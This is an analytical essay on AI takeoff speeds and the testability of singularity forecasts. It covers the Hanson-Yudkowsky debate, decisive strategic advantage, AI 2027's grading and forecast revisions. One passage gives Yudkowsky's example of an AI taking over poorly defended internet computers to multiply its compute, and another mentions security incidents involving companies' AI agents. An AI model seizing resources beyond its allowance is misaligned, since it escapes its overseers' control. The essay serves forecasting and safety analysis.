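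Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a *decisive strategic advantage*, the usual term for what the winner would gain, as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to take over the world. Bostrom argued that whether any project gets one depends mainly on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competing projects. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before the next project starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

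A project that stays six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This calculation assumes that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's work. It also does not show how large a lead would be decisive, since being far better at research does not by itself disarm a country with nuclear weapons.

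### Hanson's case against foom

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the scenario on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges. A later retelling, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution like the agricultural or industrial one. But in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson writes that he expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all workers. The two mainly disagreed about *locality*, meaning whether the change would happen in one place or all over the world.

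Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

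The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argues that this is because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* extends the argument to the world economy, which should improve most smoothly because it has the most parts.

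Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead is larger if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller if firms share standards, need one another's products or can find out what their rivals are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less dominance. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in those later cases.

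### Yudkowsky's case for it

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, whereas an AI might rewrite all of its own code.

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the debate, he explains how one system might suddenly pull ahead. In his example, an AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computers legally, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it improve only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also applies to the larger pool of computers.

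Yudkowsky also doubted that the rest of the world could match a better mind through greater numbers. Four chimpanzees are not as clever as one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large. A thousand scientists must share their knowledge in words, while a single mind that had read every paper in the field could connect their contents directly. AI programs of the time shared little of what they had learned, so he did not expect rival projects to keep up by trading improvements.

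Yudkowsky argued that improvement that feeds back into itself should either peter out or explode. Growth at a pace people can follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to passing through a keyhole. A commenter replied that in the simplest equation, dy/dt = my, the constant m can take any value. The probability of growth that people can follow therefore depends on how much of the possible range of m produces it. Doubling times from one month to ten years cover a 120-fold range of m. If m could lie anywhere within twelve factors of ten, with each factor equally likely, the probability of a doubling time in that range would be about one in six. The twelve is arbitrary, and Yudkowsky gave no better basis for a number.

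### Whose theory to trust

The two also disagreed about method. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on new theories that nobody had vetted. He preferred ideas from fields such as growth economics, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data. Yudkowsky asked him whether Moore's law would have kept to the same schedule if computers had been able to run human-level researchers since 1970. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written in 1998. Yudkowsky objected that it made artificial workers cheaper over time but left out minds that think faster than people.

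Yudkowsky added that chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or a hundred times as many researchers. Since the chips' owner can choose the better mix, the gain must be at least as large as from speed alone. This argument holds for thinking but omits the time and computing power that experiments take. Hanson's point about untested theories was stronger, though his own theory had not been tested on minds that can be copied and sped up either.

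A decade later, Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how lumpy AI progress is. A team may jump far ahead if progress comes in a few large pieces and it finds one, but not if progress comes in many small pieces, as most innovation does. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program introduced in 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself, without human games, and soon surpassed programs that had used them. Hanson replied that one big advance should change our view of AI progress no more than one big earthquake changes our view of earthquakes, though two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

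Hanson also proposed a way to test whether machine learning is unusually lumpy. Important papers get more citations, and citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields, and Hanson expected that they would not be. He admitted that the test fails if citations reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of the advance. Even if advances are evenly spread, they can still produce a sudden jump in what a machine can do. A commenter gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements each left the explosive yield at zero but together raised it to 22 kilotons.

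### What later AI supports

Hanson has been right that many organisations would take part. Several rival companies build leading AI systems, and they depend on other firms for chips, power and data. Ideas also spread between rivals. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and competitors built on it. No small team with a cheap computer cluster has outgrown the rest of the world. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people now find an overnight foom plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, but a feedback loop could still run over months.

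Yudkowsky has been closer than Hanson to being right about generality. He described Hanson as believing that AI must progress slowly because it has to duplicate all the work of human civilisation. A single language model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and summarise contracts, without a separate community of builders for each skill. But it learned these skills largely from text that people had already written, so the many small insights in Hanson's account are still present in the training data.

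Hanson's timeline has done worse. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he put a shift to much faster growth roughly a century and a half away. He later told an interviewer that human-level AI was at least a century off (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). Yudkowsky has also been surprised, writing that deep learning became general earlier and faster than he had argued in the debate. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that Yudkowsky's early writing relied too much on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement. Ngo thinks this led him to expect a jump with little time in between for people to learn and prepare. That intermediate period has already lasted several years.

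None of this settles the question of locality, because AI systems do not yet do most AI research by themselves. A better test would track how many months the leading company is ahead of its rivals as AI takes over more of that research. Yudkowsky's account implies that the lead should eventually grow, while Hanson's implies that leaks and trade should keep it small.

### Services, and companies full of researchers

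Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a version of the economy-wide forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to improve as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task. Some services would help engineers build better ones, so improvement would be recursive, but spread across the whole industry. No single system would need long-term goals. Progress could still be very fast, and people could buy superhuman abilities without having to trust one superhuman agent.

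A few companies might still come to control most AI services. Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, compares this worry to Marx and Engels' prediction that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry. This has not happened in most industries. Leading AI does not fit easily with either Drexler's or Hanson's view, since a few companies now sell general models that customers use for thousands of different tasks and, increasingly, as agents that carry out long projects.

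Several recent forecasts make an AI company the agent. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined a company running AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, and thought they might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. *AI 2027* tells a similar story about a fictional American company and a Chinese rival. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, but that experiments and regulation would keep it from going faster.

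These forecasts are less local than Yudkowsky's, because the company needs vast amounts of hardware and money before it begins. They are more local than Hanson's, because a few executives could control most of the new researchers. A government could also pressure the company or take it over, so politics affects the outcome much more than it would in an overnight foom.

### Copied minds and enhanced ones

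In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the agents of change are emulations of human brains, or "ems". Creating them doesn't require anyone to understand how intelligence works or design a better mind. Once an em has learned a job, its owner can make as many copies as there are computers to run them. Factories can then produce labour, wages fall towards the cost of hardware, and the economy might double every month or so. Hanson guessed that a typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a person, so it would experience about two thousand years if the age of ems lasted two years.

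This forecast requires brain emulation to arrive before other AI can do most human work, and so far the evidence is against that order. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each neuron behaves. Language models already do some of the jobs that Hanson gave to ems.

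Kurzweil expects people to take part in the singularity by merging with machines, through tiny devices that connect their brains to computers elsewhere. But brain implants have to pass medical trials, and patients have to want them. The biological part of an enhanced mind would also run at the speed of neurons, so an AI with no biological part might pull ahead. His forecast therefore depends on either implants arriving early or AI systems remaining tools of the people connected to them.

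### Institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect hospitals, firms, courts and governments to determine how fast AI changes the world. They presented this view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and continue it in a newsletter of the same name. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. They count even electricity as a normal technology, and compare AI to it. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around the motors.

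On this view, a more capable AI system gains little power unless people put it in charge of something, and they are slow to do so where mistakes have serious consequences. This describes hospitals and courts well, but AI companies less well, because they can use their own models even if their customers are slow to adopt them.

| Agent | How fast | Who has power afterwards | What outsiders could see |
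|---|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system | Weeks or less | The system, or whoever controls it | Perhaps nothing until it acts |
| A company running many AI researchers | Months to a few years | The company, or a state that controls it | Its data centres and products, but not the pace of its research |
| The whole economy, or AI services | Years | Many firms and owners | Growth, prices and wages |
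| Emulated minds | An economy that doubles every month or so | Owners of hardware and of the most useful ems | Brain scans first, then economic statistics |
| People merged with machines | Decades | People with implants | Medical trials and sales |
| Slow-moving institutions | Decades | Much the same institutions as now | Surveys of adoption, and productivity |

### What can happen unseen

Anyone can check an economy-wide forecast, because statistical offices publish figures on output, employment and prices. These figures come late and need revision, but no single company controls them. If the agent is one company, outsiders can count its chips and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot tell from this whether its AI systems are discovering better algorithms or answering customers' questions.

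Late in 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company's public risk report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. KSL, an American news outlet, reports that Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing exactly what drove it could give others "a road map" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the best evidence for a forecast of faster progress could help bring that progress about.

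Sarma and colleagues think that laboratories are best placed to track how much AI speeds up their own research, and that outsiders relying on indirect signs would do far worse. But competing companies have reasons not to share these figures. A company's own reports also need checking. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative.

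Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". If a local intelligence explosion gives no warning, someone who expects gradual change will learn of the mistake too late. But Yudkowsky's view is also hard to test, because he can explain every year without an explosion by saying that AI has not yet reached the threshold.

### If people decide to slow down

Many forecasters, including Good and Vinge, write as if nobody could stop the process. How convincing this is depends on who is driving the change. If thousands of firms in many countries are improving AI services, one firm stopping would make little difference. But if only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, an agreement between them could slow the process, at least until others caught up.

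Some of those companies did hold back in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. These pauses followed security incidents involving the companies' own AI agents, so forecasts were at most part of the reason.

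Amodei's essay of 12 September argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was driving progress, and urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea of independent evaluators with the access of an employee. The call for a slowdown is poor evidence that one has happened, because METR's study, which covered the weeks before and after the essay, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

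Short pauses do not excuse large errors either. If capability doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves it about 8 per cent lower than it would have been. A pause like that cannot explain why a forecast was wrong by three years, but an agreement that held the largest training runs at their present size for several years could.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can prompt a response that stops it from coming true, and that response can also remove most of the evidence that would have shown the forecast was wrong. Suppose a believer gives a 90 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030 if nobody slows AI development, and a sceptic gives 10 per cent. If nobody slows it and superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2030, that is strong evidence for the sceptic, who gave this outcome a probability of 90 per cent against the believer's 10. Now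 suppose that governments, alarmed by the believer's forecast, impose a long slowdown, under which the believer would have given superintelligence a 20 per cent chance and the sceptic 5 per cent. If superintelligence again fails to arrive, the result barely favours the sceptic, who gave it a probability of 95 per cent against the believer's 80.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Investors who expect an intelligence explosion may pay for the data centres that make one possible, and a company that believes its rival is a year from superintelligence has a reason to hurry. The same forecast might lead a regulator to impose limits and a competitor to ignore them, so it is hard to predict even whether a forecast will speed up development or slow it down.

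Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year was conditional on developers not slowing down. This is clearer than a prediction that ignores human choice, but "slowing down" needs a definition. Otherwise a forecaster could treat any delayed release as proof that the condition had failed. The definition could use a limit on the computing power of the largest training run or a minimum length for a pause, both of which would be easy to state.

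Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast changes under different policies, which would require the forecaster to give a figure for each policy. Some quantities remain useful during a slowdown. If companies stop enlarging their training runs but keep improving their algorithms, the slowdown could provide better evidence about self-sustaining acceleration than an ordinary year, because one of the inputs that usually grows would stay fixed.

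## What makes a forecast testable, and how dated forecasts have fared

To be properly testable, a forecast needs a defined event, a date or probability, an agreed way to measure whether the event has happened, a stated condition (such as no deliberate slowdown), and early signs that differ from those of rival forecasts.

A forecast is easiest to test when it gives both a date and a probability. A forecaster who calls 2027 the most likely year may give it only a 15 per cent chance, so reaching 2028 without the event would hardly count against the forecast. Even with a probability, a single forecast is hard to score. If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, they may just have been unlucky. The usual solution is to collect a hundred such forecasts and check whether about seventy come true, but a singularity happens at most once. Sarma and colleagues point out that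 nobody has a track record in predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may still be bad at predicting AGI.

Testers therefore depend on early signs, which help only if rival forecasts differ on them. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Eli Lifland (a co-author of *AI 2027*) and the start-up Mechanize disagree about timelines largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal, so a high score might not change either side's mind. But among other forecasters, those who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

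An agreed measure can also stop distinguishing between models as their scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and later models scored so close together that the test could hardly rank them. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a 2023 forecast that they would double again would have failed however much the models improved.

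### A vague forecast and a precise one

Two predictions about 2025 show how much a forecast's wording affects whether it can be tested. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet a six-figure sum that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) as competently as he does.

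| Requirement | Musk | Taelin |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event | "Smarter", with no list of tasks | Proves theorems as well as Taelin |
| Date or probability | "Probably", within a year | End of 2025, backed by a bet |
| Agreed measure | None | None named, but a contest would do |
| Early signs | None | None |
| Condition | None | None |

*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such forecasts, graded Musk's as mostly false and Taelin's as false. It added that Musk's was hard to evaluate because the abilities of AI systems are uneven.

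Taelin's forecast was precise, but it was narrower than a claim about AGI. Winning would have shown that his company had built an excellent theorem prover, but many people would have refused to call it AGI. A forecaster can make almost any claim testable by replacing it with a narrower one, so readers should ask whether the narrow event would convince them of the broad claim.

A forecast of no singularity needs the same precision. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. This forecast is dated and contradicts *AI 2027*, but whether it proves correct depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. If AI doubled the pace of research at a company where people still chose the projects, both sides could claim they were right.

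### How much evidence is enough

In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, because both are momentous events that believers have not seen and that are far away in time. They argued that rational belief in such an event requires either a sound argument from well-supported premises or good empirical evidence. They found neither for the singularity and concluded that people who believe in it do so on faith, but did not conclude that it will never happen. Thorstad makes a similar demand when objecting that nobody has established the premise of steady returns.

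In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues instead from the historical record that, sixty years after Good's paper, no system has kept improving itself without people. Attempts produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers designed every major new architecture of 2023 to 2025. If AI were improving itself, each advance should take less human effort and computing power, but companies were spending more and more. On this view, someone who predicts an event that has never happened has to provide direct evidence for it, especially if governments are to act on the prediction.

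El Louadi's two charts are weaker than the rest of his case against self-improvement. One shows yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose about fivefold. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as scores approached the top. The other shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated that line from the growth of computing power and a smooth formula linking it to performance, so it could not have shown a sudden acceleration even if one had occurred.

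The absence of an intelligence explosion since 1965 is good evidence against the views of people who expected one early, but weak evidence against the views of those who always thought it would need the computers of the 2020s. Suppose someone in 1965 gave an explosion a 50 per cent chance of ever happening, and thought that if it did, it was equally likely in any year of the next hundred. By 2025 that person should have lowered the 50 per cent to about 29. Someone who also started at 50 per cent, but put only a tenth of that chance before 2025 because computers would be too weak until then, should have lowered it only to about 47.

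Others think a modest probability is enough to act on when the stakes are high. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled a 1939 conversation in which Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, meaning about ten per cent. Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi had his reactor running three years later. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

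Waiting for proof can also mean acting too late. If an intelligence explosion takes a year, and governments need two years to pass a law and hire inspectors, they have to begin before anyone can observe the explosion. In the lectures he published with Wiblin, Christiano argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop when it matters most.

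This standard admits too much, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe and give it a one per cent chance. Precautions also have drawbacks. El Louadi thinks attention to superintelligence distracts regulators from job losses and concentrated corporate power and lets the largest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety.

Bringsjord and his co-authors disagree with Rabi partly because they address different questions. They ask whether a person should believe that the singularity is coming, while Rabi's reply is about what to do if it might be. Someone who thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of happening does not believe it is coming, but may still want to prepare. A precaution that works is worth taking if the chance of disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If the loss is a thousand times the cost of making companies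 report their progress, any chance above 0.1 per cent justifies the reports. A long pause that costs a hundred times as much as the reports is justified only if the chance is above 10 per cent. Weak evidence can therefore justify cheap measures, but someone who proposes an expensive one should have a forecast that has survived some tests.

### Ninety-five old predictions

The best-known study of past forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, first published in 2012. They used a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI, of which 95 gave a date that they could convert into an estimate for human-level AI. They classified predictions by type, such as dates, scenarios and plans, and by the method behind them, such as causal models, extrapolated trends, comparisons with similar cases, philosophical arguments and plain judgement.

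More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever the decade. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it. Their most quoted finding was that expert predictions looked the same as non-expert predictions and past predictions that had already failed.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that this finding about experts and non-experts came from a mistake in handling the spreadsheet. The published data did not record who counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error, but Sarma and colleagues still quoted the finding in 2026.

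The error did not concern forecasters' habit of placing AI about twenty years away, and that habit is a good reason to distrust their unaided judgement. However, the collection contains only published predictions. People who expect AI in two hundred years have little reason to write about it, and anyone who predicts it for next year risks being embarrassed soon if it isn't built. Twenty years may be popular partly because it is near enough to interest readers.

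### Kurzweil's record, and a forecast in parts

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, so his forecasts are easier to grade than most. He graded 147 of the predictions for 2009 himself and counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86 per cent. Armstrong then asked volunteers to grade the 2009 list, and their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong.

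When a forecast has no agreed measure, its score depends heavily on the grader. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would create most of their text by dictation. A lenient grader could give him some credit because dictation software existed and worked fairly well, but hardly anyone wrote that way.

The 2019 list did worse. Armstrong divided it into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned grades, more than half of which were the lowest available. Computing did keep getting cheaper, so Kurzweil's underlying trend was much more reliable than the predictions he drew from it. He drew his 2029 and 2045 dates from the same trend, which is a reason for caution about them.

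Grading the inputs to a forecast can reveal more than grading its date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. A reader's comment on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later review of the model. Alexander found that Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but that she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year when the actual rate was closer to 200 per cent. Over five years, the rate she expected compounds to about a fourfold improvement, and the actual rate to about 240-fold.

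Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper about a relatively easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the simplest improvements. She had said that this was the input she was least sure about. Because she had published each input separately, critics could find the mistake and correct it without discarding the rest of the model, which they could not do with a forecast that gives only a year.

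### Good, Vinge and a bet on mathematics

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist before the end of the twentieth century. No such machine existed by then, but "more likely than not" could mean 55 per cent, which would make the miss unremarkable. His argument that such a machine would cause an intelligence explosion remains untested because the machine did not arrive. Von Foerster's doomsday date for population growth failed much more clearly, because governments count people and nobody has a similar count of intelligence.

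Vinge's window for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence remains open until the end of 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but few of his critics would have disagreed with that part of his forecast.

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to find a disagreement they could settle sooner. Yudkowsky expected more sudden progress in AI and Christiano expected smoother trends, so in late 2021 they compared predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

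In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions. Yudkowsky had thought this outcome at least twice as likely as Christiano had. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust his view about twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, which is very weak evidence.

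How well Christiano's forecasts did also depended on the event. He was wrong about the medal, but he was right about the hardest problem on the paper, which he had separately given an AI a 4 per cent chance of solving. Gemini earned its 35 points by solving five problems completely and missed the sixth, which was the hardest by the rule he had proposed. The bet is also only indirect evidence about takeoff, since an AI could win a gold medal with or without an intelligence explosion.

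The medal forecast was the only correct one among the five that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by mid-August 2026. The incorrect ones included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the website chooses the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

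### AI 2027 after its first year

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make *AI 2027* as concrete and quantitative as possible. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague stories are more likely to come true, but a detailed story contains specific hypotheses even if it is unlikely as a whole.

Kokotajlo already had a good reputation for this kind of writing. In 2021 he published a scenario that ran to 2026, and Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right. Alexander also listed some misses, including two about export controls and propaganda. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. Alexander is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge.

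*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. It estimated that overall progress was about 0.65 times as fast as the scenario predicted, where 1 would mean on schedule.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
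| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rival | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging all 15 gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, so the team sensibly preferred to average by category, even though this gave them a worse grade.

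Other choices had a similar effect. The time horizon of AI systems, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on their originally published graph, which contained an error. The worst score was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team attributed this mostly to the team having lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. A randomised trial by METR had since found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The low score is therefore due more to a mistaken starting estimate than to slow progress afterwards.

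The team found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule. It judged a passage that said AI systems in 2025 would function more like employees to be "fairly accurate", but AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's similar prediction about agents joining the workforce as a miss. Both verdicts can be honest because neither prediction included a number. A commenter on the grading said that nobody can score the scenario's claims about whether its AI systems really share human goals, at least until something goes wrong.

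At 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It also warned that even at the end of 2026, people would probably not be able to say with high confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027. *AI 2027* is one of the most detailed singularity forecasts published, but a year of results could test only the early part of its scenario.

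The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the team relies on the wrong measure. He compared its curves with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He thinks benchmarks are weighted towards tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and real work is messier. If he is right, AI progress can match a forecast on the forecast's own measure but lag behind it in the ability that matters for a takeoff.

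### Learning from evidence, or escaping it

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. In December 2025, it moved its forecast about four years later, as 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article in the Japanese technology press. The latest change, in November 2026, returned the forecast to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

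| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with later medians |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding: 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) or early 2030s (Lifland's) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 50 per cent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

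These rows do not all date the same event, so a reader who compares only the years will misjudge how far the team's forecasts moved. For example, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the February forecasts as a single window for AGI, from 2029 to 2032. The team had already tried to correct such misunderstandings in a January post on the AI Futures Project blog. But the team itself had chosen the title *AI 2027*, and it took more than seven months to add a note to the scenario explaining that its medians were later than 2027.

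A forecaster who moves a date in response to new evidence is doing better than one who ignores the evidence. But revision can also let a forecaster avoid being proved wrong. This happens when the event always stays the same number of years away, when the forecaster changes the definition after a miss, or when each failure is explained by an excuse that nobody mentioned beforehand. A useful check is whether outsiders can guess the direction of the next revision. A forecaster who postpones the date by a year every year could have foreseen the delays and should have made the whole change at once.

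The AI Futures Project does well on several of these points. It moved its dates in both directions and graded its old forecast in public. In November it also published evidence that its own model had failed a test. METR's figures implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance.

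The team's next step is more debatable. One of its methods kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This is a standard way to learn from an observation if the model is sound. But this model had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to what happened, so it may be wrong in ways that selecting among its simulations cannot fix. The team looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no strong conclusion. It also tried simpler extrapolations that depend less on the model, and most of these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

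All these results depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of it to AI. At the low end, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.2.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint, that the revision came months too late. He argued that METR's report should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar acceleration. A forecaster could fairly answer that companies have an interest in reporting fast progress, and that confirmation by an outside group is stronger evidence than their own claims. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. He added that he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end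 of 2028.

The November forecast has a date, but its definition of a superhuman AI researcher is hard to test. The team says one exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best ones and have no AI. No company will face that choice, so observers will have to guess what it would have done. The forecast's condition, like Christiano's, also depends on what counts as slowing down.

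Even a clear miss would barely distinguish some rival forecasts. Suppose the team gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 60 per cent chance and Mowshowitz gives it 45. The team then gives a 40 per cent chance that none arrives and Mowshowitz gives 55, so if none does, that is weak evidence in his favour. Comparing the team's forecast with that of Erdil, whose median for full automation of AI research is 2040, would be much more informative.

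### What experts say, and what they were asked

Surveys can show whether people close to the work find a forecast plausible, but they cannot test it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the date from a survey the year before.

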